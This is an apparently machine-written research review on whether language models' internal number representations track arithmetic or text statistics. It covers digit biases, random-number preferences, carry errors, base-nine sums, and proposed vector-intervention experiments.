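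The models' vectors reflected the gap between each of the three pairs of months in the question, but Llama-3.1-8B relied on only the pattern for the first pair, January and March. Removing that pattern in the middle layers sharply reduced the model's accuracy, while removing the other two hardly affected it. Similar patterns appeared in control prompts, which suggests that they can arise just because the months occur together.

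Arora and colleagues also found that the pattern for the answer emerges around layers 17 and 18 in Llama-3.1-8B, where Feucht and colleagues located the addition. The pattern for a gap in hours could replace the one for the same gap in months, as one would expect if the tasks share a representation of numbers. But their analysis sorted answers by their place in a cycle of twelve, so it couldn't distinguish a sum of 3 from a sum of 15 or show whether the other models also add in base ten.

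Evidence from a newer model suggests that Llama's reliance on waves may not be typical. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) used distributed alignment search to find 22 directions that control the answer in Google's Gemma4-12B-it. The 11 most wave-like directions accounted for only 23% of the effect in Gemma, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B.

The numeral system still affects how Gemma stores an answer, because Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time. While writing the 5 in 52, it must also store the 2 for the next step. Juan and colleagues split the 22 directions into 9 that mostly control the digit being written and 13 that have little immediate effect. They then combined the 9 from a run with the answer 52 and the 13 from a run with the answer 67. In 52% of cases the model wrote 57, the first digit of one answer followed by the second digit of the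 other. A second recent model, Ministral-3-14B, showed the same delayed effect.

Other results from Gemma fit arithmetic better than they fit the written form of the question. The model arranges numbers in much the same way whether it reaches them by addition or subtraction, and from text or an image. Directions learned from text recovered only part of the effect when the researchers reused them on images, and vice versa. But after a single rotation and rescaling for each pair of conditions, changes learned in one format had on average 91% of the effect of changes learned in the other. The researchers also used only additions in text to fit a rotation that moves each number's vector to the next number's. It picked out the right next number in 65 to 70% of new cases, including in the other conditions. The rotation matches the step from each number to its successor in arithmetic, but the researchers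 tested it by comparing vectors, not by changing the model's answers, so the result doesn't show that Gemma uses the rotation to calculate.

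## What do numerical errors and preferences reveal?

A model's correct sums usually fit both arithmetic and common text, so its errors could be more informative. When adding 47 and 54, which make 101, a model that makes small arithmetic errors should write 102 about as often as 100, while one biased towards numbers that are common in text should write 100 much more often. Researchers have found errors of both kinds. But a model can be biased towards a common answer while representing the right one internally, so the direction of an error is only indirect evidence about what the number geometry represents.

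### Too many small digits

Numbers in text start with small digits more often than with large ones. Benford's law gives the share that start with the digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

The formula above gives 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and 4.6% for 9. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed the pattern in 1881, because the early pages of logarithm tables were more worn than the later ones. The pattern follows from the 1/n rule for the frequency of numbers, which makes the mentions in a range proportional to the range's length on a logarithmic scale. The range from d to d + 1 has length log₁₀(d + 1) − log₁₀ d, which is the formula.

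Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found in *Benford's Curse* that the digits in Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte collection of text for training open models, closely follow Benford's law. They then tested whether language models write too many small digits. Their seven tasks were addition and subtraction, multiplication, division, evaluating functions, finding roots to the nearest whole number, solving linear equations and continuing sequences. Each task had more than 1,000 problems, chosen so that every digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often in the correct answers, so an unbiased model should write each digit about 10% of the time.

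All six models wrote too many small digits, especially 1. In Mistral-7B, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, while 8 and 9 were too rare. The skew was much stronger in wrong answers. Shao and colleagues recorded the first wrong digit in these answers and found that those digits closely followed Benford's law.

This match is a little odd, because the law applies to first digits. For second digits, the same reasoning gives 12.0% for 0 and 8.5% for 9, and later digits are almost evenly distributed. A model that had learned how often people write each number would favour small digits mainly at the start of an answer. A model that also favours 1 in the middle of a long number has a cruder preference for the digit itself.

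To find where the bias arises, Shao and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate vector directly into scores for the next token. When the model was uncertain, the preference for small digits emerged mostly in the last layers and mainly in the MLPs. They also measured how strongly the MLP neurons favoured each digit, and the totals correlated with the digit frequencies in the corpus at 0.949. This high correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because there are only ten digits and any steady decline from 1 to 9 would correlate well with the corpus.

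Finally, they switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1 whenever the model was writing digits. The table gives some of the results:

| Model and task | Share of 1s before | Share of 1s after | Problems corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, roots | 21.6% | 10.7% | 0.35% | −0.08 |
| Mistral-7B, sequences | 11.9% | 10.7% | 0.54% | −1.42 |
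| Qwen2.5-7B, linear equations | 15.9% | 14.1% | 5.05% | +0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sequences | 14.1% | 12.4% | 4.73% | +1.34 |

The neurons affect how often a model writes 1, but removing them made nearly as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. For Qwen2.5-7B on linear equations, 5.05% of problems changed from wrong to right, but accuracy rose by only 0.68 percentage points, so about 4.4% must have changed from right to wrong. Shao and colleagues take the corrected answers as evidence that the bias causes some errors. They don't claim that the digit frequencies in the corpus cause the bias, since showing this would require changing the training text.

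### Common numbers and accuracy

Earlier studies measured how often models were right, but not the direction of their errors. According to Shao and colleagues, Razeghi and others reported in 2022 that models did better on numerical tasks when the terms involved were more frequent in the training data. Barman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by McCoy and others among those in which performance fell sharply on inputs unlike the training data. Both results concern models that newer ones have long surpassed, and neither implies that the models weren't adding, since a pupil who can add may also be better at 24 + 36 than at 23 + 37 after practising it more.

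Errors on simple sums are also becoming rare, as the results for OLMo 2 32B showed, so researchers need longer calculations to learn much from errors. Alternatively, they can ask questions that have no wrong answer and see which numbers the model prefers.

### Preferences when no answer is wrong

If a model followed only the frequency of numbers in text, its most likely random number would be 1, and it would choose 20 far more often than 19. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) tested 15 pairs of models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Ansari asked each model for a random whole number from 1 to N and calculated the probability of each answer instead of collecting answers. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the number's tokens and the probability of stopping after them. Without the probability of stopping,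 an answer of 17 would also count as an answer of 1.

Before tuning, the models didn't choose numbers in proportion to how often they appear in text. When choosing from 1 to 100, the typical base model picked the multiples of ten between the endpoints 0.92 times as often as an even spread would. It picked 1, the most common number in text, about a third as often as the average number between the endpoints. A base model predicts what comes next in a particular text, and the most common number overall is a poor guess after a request for a random number. Ansari's prompts for these models also included two examples, with the answers 4 and 9, which may have contributed to this result.

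After tuning, the multiples of ten almost disappeared from the models' choices, as did 1 and 100. The other multiples of five fell from 1.10 times their even share to 0.16. All 15 models spread their choices less evenly after tuning. When the range was 1 to 30, the probability that Gemma 3 4B gave to 17 rose from about 3% to 99.96%. For Qwen3-1.7B, the most likely number was 17 before tuning, at 17.8%, and 15 afterwards, at 99.3%.

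So a tuned model can have a strong preference that its base model lacked, and we can't assume that the preference comes from pretraining text. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) collected 75,600 random numbers from six models in seven languages and attributed the uneven results to training data, but didn't compare models before and after tuning. Tuning data has its own patterns, so Ansari's result doesn't rule out every explanation based on text. Ansari also had to use a chat format for the tuned models and example questions for the base models, which could account for part of the difference.

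Models show the opposite preference when they give investment advice. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and asked them to divide each client's money among 20 products. Depending on the model, between 89% and 100% of the percentages were multiples of five, although the prompt didn't ask for round figures. If every whole-number percentage were equally likely, the share would be about 20%. When the models had to search the web first, the share fell to between 63% and 69% for the three GPT-5.4 models, but only to 96% for GPT-4o.

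Human advisers presumably like round percentages too, so models could have picked up this habit from text. But round figures also make the arithmetic easier, because the percentages have to add up to 100. Tuned models also avoid round numbers in one task and use almost nothing but round numbers in another. The starting vector for the token 20 is the same in both tasks, so neither preference is much evidence of what that vector represents.

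### A correct calculation with a biased output

A model can calculate correctly and still write a common digit when it is unsure. Suppose the next digit of an answer is either 1 or 7, the correct digit is 7, and the model's calculation favours 7 by 3 to 1. If both digits were equally common, 7 would get a probability of 75%. But by Benford's law, 1 is about 5.2 times as common as 7 at the start of a number. Bayes' rule combines the two ratios by multiplying them:

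P(7) / P(1) = 3 × (0.058 / 0.301) = 0.58

The digit 7 now gets 37% and 1 gets 63%, so the model will probably write 1 even though its calculation pointed to 7. If the calculation had favoured 7 by 20 to 1, the ratio would be 3.9 and 7 would get 79%.

Favouring 1 is the better policy on ordinary text. A calculation that gives the right digit 3-to-1 odds is correct 75% of the time. If 1 is 5.2 times as common as 7, always writing 1 is correct 84% of the time. On tasks like those of Shao and colleagues, where 1 and 7 are equally common, always writing 1 is correct only half the time. A test with evenly distributed digits exposes the bias well, but it also penalises a habit that reduces errors on ordinary text.

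A model whose vector for 7 was distorted so that it resembled the vector for 1 could make the same mistake, but the two explanations differ in other predictions. If the output is biased, the errors should be one-sided and become rarer as the calculation becomes more certain. When the correct digit is 1 and the calculation favours it over 7 by 3 to 1, the model gives 1 a probability of 94%, so it seldom writes 7 by mistake. The results of Shao and colleagues fit this fairly well, since the skew was strongest in wrong answers and emerged late in the network.

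One of their examples is hard to explain as a misrepresented quantity, because the model only had to copy a number already in the text. While solving an equation, the model correctly wrote −5240 = 524p, but in the next step it copied the number as −5241. With the neurons for 1 switched off, it copied −5240.

Internal vectors provide more direct evidence. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B sums of three-digit numbers and trained probes to find the first digit of the correct answer. They balanced the data so that the model was wrong half the time, so a probe that copied the model's answer would score about 50%. In the later layers, several kinds of probe scored above 90%.

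The probes might have been doing the addition themselves, since the model's vectors also contain the two numbers to be added. Sun and colleagues could read those numbers at layer 5 but could recover the correct answer only in much later layers, which suggests that the model had done at least part of the addition by then. They conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the answer. This roughly matches the example with 1 and 7, where the calculation favours the right digit but not strongly enough.

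Preferences can also change while arithmetic stays largely intact. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B for numbers from 1 to 40. Switching off a single neuron raised the share of 17s from 2% to 77% on prompts with wordings they hadn't used to choose that neuron. The model still passed their basic checks of arithmetic, copying and comparison, although some sums in a larger set were sensitive to the change.

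In principle, researchers could measure the output preference separately and subtract it. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) does something like this for models that grade texts. It averages the probability of each score over many requests for a random number and uses the result to correct the grades. For arithmetic, researchers would have to measure the preference in a task very similar to arithmetic, because models treat round numbers so differently in random choices than in investment plans.

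Biased outputs don't explain every error, and some errors seem to come partly from the number geometry. Kadlčík and colleagues found that how precisely a model's embeddings encode numbers accounts for a large part of its errors in elementary arithmetic. Adjusting the embeddings to fit the wave pattern more closely reduced these errors.

### Mistakes and deviant addition

Even without output preferences, a list of answers can't determine which function a model has learned to compute. Barman and colleagues made this point about correct answers with Kripke's "quus", a rule that departs from addition once a number reaches 57. Incorrect answers don't determine the function either. We can define a function that gives the model's own answer for every addition problem it has ever answered, and the true sum for all others. If the model answered 115 to 68 + 57, this function also gives 115. Measured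 against this function, the model has never made a mistake, so the best-fit rule would lead to this result if we allowed any function as a candidate.

Kripke raised the problem for people. One might say that someone means addition by "plus" because they are disposed to give the sum when asked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* lists among the objections to this view that our dispositions cover only finitely many cases and that some of them are dispositions to make systematic errors. A blog essay, *The Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (2025), imagines an adult called Johnson who always forgets to carry, and so answers 115 to 68 + 57, but who answers general questions about addition correctly. Johnson seems to mean addition and do it badly. His method gives 119 for 68 + 51 but only 110 for 68 + 52, and if shown this, he would presumably see that something was wrong.

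Barman and colleagues made the problem testable by checking how a model reaches its answer. They gave models a rule for adding column by column and asked them to write down every step and then the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those also had every step correct. In the other 66, it reached the right answer without correctly following the given rule. It may have added in some other way, so this isn't evidence that it was computing a deviant function, but it does show that a correct sum is weak evidence that a model used a particular procedure.

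Accuracy also fell as the numbers got longer, from 90% at five digits to 39% at 35 digits for Qwen3-32B, and from 82% to 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Barman and colleagues see this as a failure to extend the rule. But a 35-digit sum also has seven times as many columns where an error can occur as a five-digit one. If errors were independent and equally likely in every column, Qwen's accuracy would fall to about 0.90⁷ = 48% and Llama's to 0.82⁷ = 25%. Occasional errors in applying the right rule could therefore explain most of Qwen's decline, but not Llama's.

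In another test, Qwen3-32B wrote a correct general formula for 191 of 214 word problems. When it applied these formulas to new problems, it got 181 of the 191 right with ordinary numbers, but only 90 with numbers from a more extreme range. The formulas were the same, so the extra errors came from applying them.

None of this refutes Kripke's sceptic, who can invent a deviant rule that also fits the written steps. But a function that only lists a model's past answers doesn't predict which sums the model will get wrong next. A pattern of errors can still be evidence if only one candidate explanation predicts it and it holds for sums that weren't used to find it.

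### Errors that only one candidate predicts

Errors near a carry are a good example of errors that reflect arithmetic itself. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. Most of its wrong digits were off by one, and they occurred mainly where the total of the columns to the right was close to a value that would change the carry. The researchers measure this closeness with a carry potential, Φ. To calculate Φ, they add up each column to the right without carrying, divide the nearest total by 10, the next by 100 and so on, and sum the results. The correct carry is Φ rounded down.

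In 150 + 249, the tens add up to 9 and the units to 9, so for the hundreds digit Φ is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99. The correct carry is 0, but only just. In 120 + 231, Φ is 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51, which is nowhere near a whole number. If the model estimates Φ with random noise of standard deviation σ, its error rate should be

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The best fit was σ ≈ 0.05, which gives an error rate of 42% when Φ is 0.99 and practically zero when it is 0.51. The formula accounted for 80% of the variation in the measured error rates.

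This pattern depends on how large the rest of the sum is compared with the next power of ten. The answer's frequency and spelling don't predict it. Carrying is part of the numeral system, so the errors are evidence of addition in base ten, as were Llama's answers that were exactly 100 too large.

Errors can also depend on the ratio between two numbers. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports on a model that had to choose the larger of two three-digit numerals after seeing 8,192 examples. The model's accuracy fell from 97% when one number was half the other to 68% when they differed by a fifteenth. All the numerals had three digits, so length can't explain the result. This is evidence that the model uses a scale of size rather than just spelling, though the use of number words in text follows ratios too.

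The strongest evidence that a model has learned text statistics would be errors that a biased output can't explain. In the invented case of 17 × 24, a model that answers 398 may have calculated 408 and then given the answer more common in text. We could test this by asking whether 17 × 24 is more than 400, which the model can answer without writing a number. If it says yes, the right product is probably available inside the model. If it says no, and makes the same error whenever it has to use the product, then the common answer has replaced the true one in its calculations too.

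## What experiment would separate arithmetic from the statistics of text?

A model's errors and preferences are only indirect evidence of its number geometry. A more direct test would change the geometry and measure the effect on performance. Williams suggests moving a model's internal vectors into a closer match with one candidate target, then with a rival, and comparing the improvements. If the model relies on its match with arithmetic, strengthening that match should help more than strengthening its match with word use. Weakening each match should reduce performance most for the one the model relies on.

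### A precedent with cities

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, carried out part of such a test on GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2, two models with fewer than two billion parameters. They trained probes to predict a city's latitude and longitude from the model's internal vector for its name, and then used the probes to move the vectors. Each step changed a vector h to

h − ∂L/∂h,

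where L is the distance between the location the probe reads and the true one. Repeating the step brings the two locations together, and reversing the sign drives them apart.

Chen and colleagues moved GPT-Neo's vectors at layer 12 while the model completed sentences of the form "[city] is located in the country of". Accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points after 80 steps towards the true locations and fell almost to zero after 80 steps away from them. They suggest that extra spatial information hardly helped because the model was already close to the best it could do.

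The steps away may also have moved the vectors to values the model never produces, where it could fail regardless of what the vectors represent. Random steps of the same size would have tested this, but the study reports random steps only for a separate task, in which a classifier named the country from the model's last layer. In that task, steps towards the true location raised accuracy and steps away lowered it, while random steps made no difference. Moving Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires also raised the scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan and China, but not by enough to change the answer.

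The study had no rival target to compare with the true map. Writers often mention neighbouring cities together, so a move towards the true map may also have improved the match with co-occurrence. The study also measured accuracy, whereas Williams considers likelihood the right standard for these models. This may matter little for questions about a city's country, because the likely answer is usually also the true one. The two probably differ for capitals, where Williams expects "Australia" to occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". An experiment on numbers needs similar cases, where the likely answer differs from the true one.

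### Numbers on which the targets disagree

To compare arithmetic with text statistics, we need a model whose training text we can analyze. OLMo 2 is a possible choice because its developers have published its training corpus. For every pair of numbers in the test, we would calculate the ratio between them, the edit distance between their numerals, and how much more often they occur together in the corpus than chance predicts. Each measure would give one table of distances.

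The tables must not be too similar. If two tables have a correlation of r, the part of one that can't be predicted from the other has a standard deviation √(1 − r²) times that of the whole table. This factor is 0.95 at a correlation of 0.3 but only 0.44 at 0.9, where less than half of the spread is useful for telling the tables apart. Picking numbers at random would work badly because, as Rinaldi and Marelli found, the use of number words follows ratios.

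Suppose we compare 300 with 299, 380 and 750. The closest in size is 299, the closest in spelling is 380, and the closest in use could easily be 750, because people give both 300 and 750 as round figures. In the table below, the co-occurrence distances and the model's distances are invented. The model starts with all three numbers equally far from 300.

| Distance from 300 | to 299 | to 380 | to 750 |
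|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the ratio | 0.003 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| Edit distance | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Co-occurrence (invented) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Model before any change (invented) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model after a step towards arithmetic | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| Model after a step towards spelling | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Model after a step towards co-occurrence | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.93 |

To make the targets comparable, we rescale each target's three distances to average 1. For each target, we then move the model's distances towards it by the same total amount, 0.1, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the three changes. Moving a tenth of the way to each target would make the comparison unfair, because the arithmetic distances differ most from the model's and the step towards arithmetic would be about two and a half times as large as the step towards spelling.

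But three distances are too few. In these columns, the arithmetic and co-occurrence distances have a correlation of −0.72, so a change that brings the model closer to arithmetic tends to take it further from co-occurrence, and we couldn't tell which had helped. Including the other three pairs solves this. If the co-occurrence distances are 0.6 for 299 and 380, 0.8 for 299 and 750, and 0.7 for 380 and 750, the correlation over all six pairs is only −0.15. The edit distances are even less correlated with arithmetic, at −0.05. A real experiment would use hundreds of numbers and make the same check.

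### Moving the vectors

In practice we move vectors, not distances. For a target with distances T(i, j), the mismatch with the model is

M = Σ (d(i, j) − T(i, j))²,

where d(i, j) is the rescaled distance between the vectors for i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs. Calculus gives the direction in which each vector should move to reduce M fastest. We then move the whole set by the same total distance for every target.

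The moves should apply to the numbers in the question, before the model has worked out an answer. In Llama-3.1-8B this means before layer 18, where the swaps between months and sums located the addition. Moving the vector that holds the answer would give the model the result. The moves should also stay within directions that later layers use, because a change in an unused direction could improve the match with every target without affecting the model's output.

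As a control, we shuffle the arithmetic table, for instance by treating 299 as 750. This keeps the distances but assigns them to the wrong pairs of numbers. A step towards the shuffled table is as large and orderly as a step towards arithmetic, so it is a stricter control than random noise. A hundred such shuffles would show how much performance changes when the structure is meaningless.

This test of size should leave the periodic features alone, because moving 299 closer to 300 could make their last digits harder to tell apart and so harm exact sums. If the model uses size to choose among candidates with the same last two digits, better size information should mainly remove answers that are wrong by 100 or so. To test the periodic features separately, we could sharpen either the vectors' cycle of ten or their cycle of seven by the same amount. Both cycles belong to arithmetic, so a larger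 gain from the cycle of ten would point to the numeral system.

### What each hypothesis predicts

We would score every move twice, once on sums and once on text that the model hasn't seen in training. On the text, the score is the probability the model gives to the words and numbers that actually come next. The results should look different depending on what the later layers rely on:

| What the later layers rely on | Change that most improves sums | Change that most improves text prediction |
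|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Towards arithmetic | Towards arithmetic |
| Spelling | Towards spelling | Towards spelling |
| Co-occurrence | Towards co-occurrence, if any | Towards co-occurrence |
| Different structures for different tasks | Towards arithmetic | Towards co-occurrence |
| A single blend of size and usage | Towards the blend | Towards the same blend |
| None of these distances | No better than shuffled | No better than shuffled |

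A model could combine arithmetic and text statistics in two ways. It might use one part of its vectors to add and another to choose a likely word, in which case each task would have its own best target. Or it might have a single scale that compromises between size and usage. To look for a compromise, we could mix the two tables in different proportions and find the proportion that helps most. The best mixture will always fit at least as well as either table alone, so we should choose the proportion using some of the numbers and test it on the rest.

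A model trained only on text learns to predict text, so text prediction is the score that matters most. The strongest evidence that its number structure mirrors arithmetic would be that moving the structure a step towards arithmetic improves text prediction more than moving it a step towards co-occurrence does. Better sums alone would be weaker evidence. For a model that developers later trained on checked answers, correct sums become the main score.

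A model could easily rely on quantity to predict the totals in a table and on usage to predict the number after "a crowd of about". Few sentences require a calculation, so an average over all text would hide much of this difference. It would help to score the two kinds of text separately.

We shouldn't expect large improvements. Training has already adjusted the embeddings to predict text, and if it had found the best position for each, every small move would make the average prediction slightly worse. Close to such an optimum, the harm is proportional to the square of the step size. The comparison would then depend on which lost match worsens prediction most. Improvements are more likely for rare numbers, whose vectors training has adjusted less often.

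### Changing the text instead

Another approach is to train a new model on edited text. Earlier corpus edits removed the link between numbers and their surroundings. To separate arithmetic from usage, an edit should change a habit of writers but leave the arithmetic unchanged. For example, a program could swap 100 and 103 wherever they are approximations, so that "about 100 people" becomes "about 103 people", but keep them wherever a sum or a price depends on the exact value. If the new model's vector for 103 ended up near those for 50 and 200, that part of the geometry would come from usage. If it were still evenly spaced between those for 102 and 104, usage would have had little influence on it.

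As with the traced map, this experiment shows where the geometry comes from but doesn't settle what it represents. It could still make the intervention more decisive. Distances by size and by usage are hard to separate in ordinary text, but an editor can make them differ for as many numbers as necessary. However, a model trained on the edited text might learn to rely on different structures from one trained on ordinary text.

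### Sums in base nine

We can also change the notation instead of the model. In base nine, 58 + 36 is 105, because 8 + 6 is one nine and five units, and the carried 1 brings the next column to nine. Addition itself is unchanged, but the familiar answer, 94, is wrong. A model that had learned only which numerals usually follow "58 + 36" would still answer 94.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 and three other models of the time 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. GPT-4's accuracy was:

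| Base | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Reasoning step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |

GPT-4 had mostly understood the instruction, since it could name the next number in base 9 90% of the time. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10, so familiarity seems to matter more than similarity to base 10. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models relied partly on procedures that don't transfer to other bases.

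GPT-4 may still have done more than memorise its sums. With sixteen worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy in base nine rose to 88.4%. A person can also know how many nine is and still forget to carry at nine. Wu and colleagues expect that people would do worse in an unfamiliar base too if they had little time, and they point out that base-nine sums have slightly more digits on average.

These results are from early 2023, and later models do better, at least when they can try repeatedly. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models problems in bases 7 and 10 with up to ten digits, and explained the carrying rule for base 7. Every model solved every base-ten addition at least once in 32 attempts, but an average of 40% of the base-seven multiplications remained unsolved. A model with 1.5 billion parameters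 solved only 8% of three-digit base-seven additions on its first attempt, but 98% within 32. One success in 32 attempts is a generous standard, but this result shows that a model can score low on its first attempt because its procedure is unreliable, and not only because it lacks one.

Success is also ambiguous, because a model can convert the problem to base ten and convert the answer back. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints responses to the base-seven sum 66 + 50. One converts the numbers to 48 and 35 in base ten, adds them to get 83, and converts back to 146. Another adds directly in base seven. The first method requires knowing what the numerals stand for, but the addition itself could use the same mechanism as any base-ten sum, so it is not evidence of a number geometry that is independent of the base.

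### New symbols for the digits

Replacing the digits with other symbols changes how the numerals look but keeps the arithmetic and base ten. In *Semantic Deception*, de Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave four models a dictionary of invented symbols and asked them to add. When the symbols were meaningless strings of letters, the models gave the right sum in 94% to 100% of trials. When the symbols were words that together formed a question, they did so in 40% to 94%. In one case, 34825 + 6071 became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The study used only five sums, so the percentages are rough, but the mathematics was the same each time and only the associations of the words differed.

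Unfamiliar digits lower accuracy even when their meanings aren't misleading. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, wrote the same 336 calculations in twenty other scripts, including Devanagari and Thai. Accuracy fell on average by about 66% to 87% in four large models, although these models could translate between 77% and 92% of such numerals into ordinary digits. Listing each digit with its familiar counterpart helped more than any other change to the prompt. Accuracy was also lower in scripts that the tokenizer splits into more pieces per digit. So a model can fail in a new script because it doesn't map the symbols to its usual number vectors, in which case the failure is weak evidence about what those vectors represent.

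A better test would examine which neurons the model uses while it works in the new notation. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes a method for doing this with symbolic sums, word problems and code. The method finds the neurons the model uses in all three formats, switches off either these neurons or all the others, and copies their activity from a successful run in one format into a failed run in another. With base nine, we could check whether a model uses the same neurons as in base ten, and whether it uses them before or after translating. If it used the same neurons to add directly in base nine, that would be better evidence of arithmetic than correct answers alone.

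### How the design could fail

Moving the vectors might push them outside their normal range, as may have happened in the experiment with cities. The vector for a number already varies from sentence to sentence. If the moves are smaller than the usual difference between the vectors for 300 in two different sentences, the model should be able to handle them. We should also check that the model's predictions for unrelated words nearby stay the same.

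The same move can mean different things in different models because they tokenise numbers differently. *MIB* (2025) notes that Llama and GPT-2 write numerical answers as single tokens, while Qwen and Gemma write them digit by digit. A model that receives 300 as three tokens has no starting vector for the whole number. A move might also improve the first digit of the model's answer but spoil the second, and exact scoring would count that as a failure. Using single-token numbers avoids these problems, but the results may not extend to longer numbers.

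If 6 + 8 = 14 appears many times in a model's training text, the model may retrieve the answer without using the geometry of 6 and 8. Moving their vectors would then only make the question harder to recognise. If the training corpus is public, we can search it for each sum and leave those that occur out of the test. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so plenty of sums should remain.

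A tuned assistant may avoid round numbers even if its base model didn't, and the co-occurrence table from the original corpus doesn't describe what the model learned during tuning. We would therefore have to test both the base model and the tuned one, with a success standard suited to each. The model should also answer without writing out its reasoning or using a calculator, since either could correct a mistake caused by the move.

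Finally, co-occurrence is only one statistic of text. Even if arithmetic predicted the model's number structure better than co-occurrence did, the model could still be relying on a richer statistic, such as which number most probably follows an entire sentence. Richer statistics are harder to distinguish from arithmetic. In a corpus that contained every sum with only correct answers, for example, the most probable continuation of every sum would be its correct answer.

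### Targets with exactly the same structure

Williams notes that the experiment works only if the two targets are not in perfect correspondence. The mismatch M depends on a target only through its table of distances, so two targets with the same table have the same mismatch with every arrangement of the vectors, and any change to the vectors that improves the match with one improves the match with the other equally. Their correlation r is 1, so √(1 − r²) is zero.

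The same reasoning applies when we compare how well the vectors preserve addition instead of distance. Numerals and numbers correspond exactly under addition, so no intervention on the vectors can make them match one better and the other worse. Using more numbers, smaller steps or a better layer would not help. Changing the base would not help either, because base-nine numerals also correspond exactly to numbers under addition.

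An experiment could test for a relation on which numerals and numbers differ, such as the number of digits, but the result would apply only to tasks that use that relation. If a model relied on digit counts to format a column of figures, that would be evidence that it represents numerals in that task. We still wouldn't know what the same vectors represent when the model only adds.

A theory of content then has to consider how the model's states are connected to other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider what a state carries information about and why training selected it. Suppose the same internal state arises from "14", "fourteen", "XIV" and a picture of fourteen dots. These inputs share a number but no numeral, so the state carries information about the number whichever of them appears. If the state arises only from the characters "14", the numeral is at least as good a candidate for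 what the state represents.

A model's training history can suggest that it represents numerals or that it represents numbers, depending on whether training rewarded a particular numeral or any way of writing the right value. Two models whose histories differ in this way could respond identically to every intervention. Under a theory in which what a model represents depends partly on what training selected for, one could still represent numerals and the other numbers.
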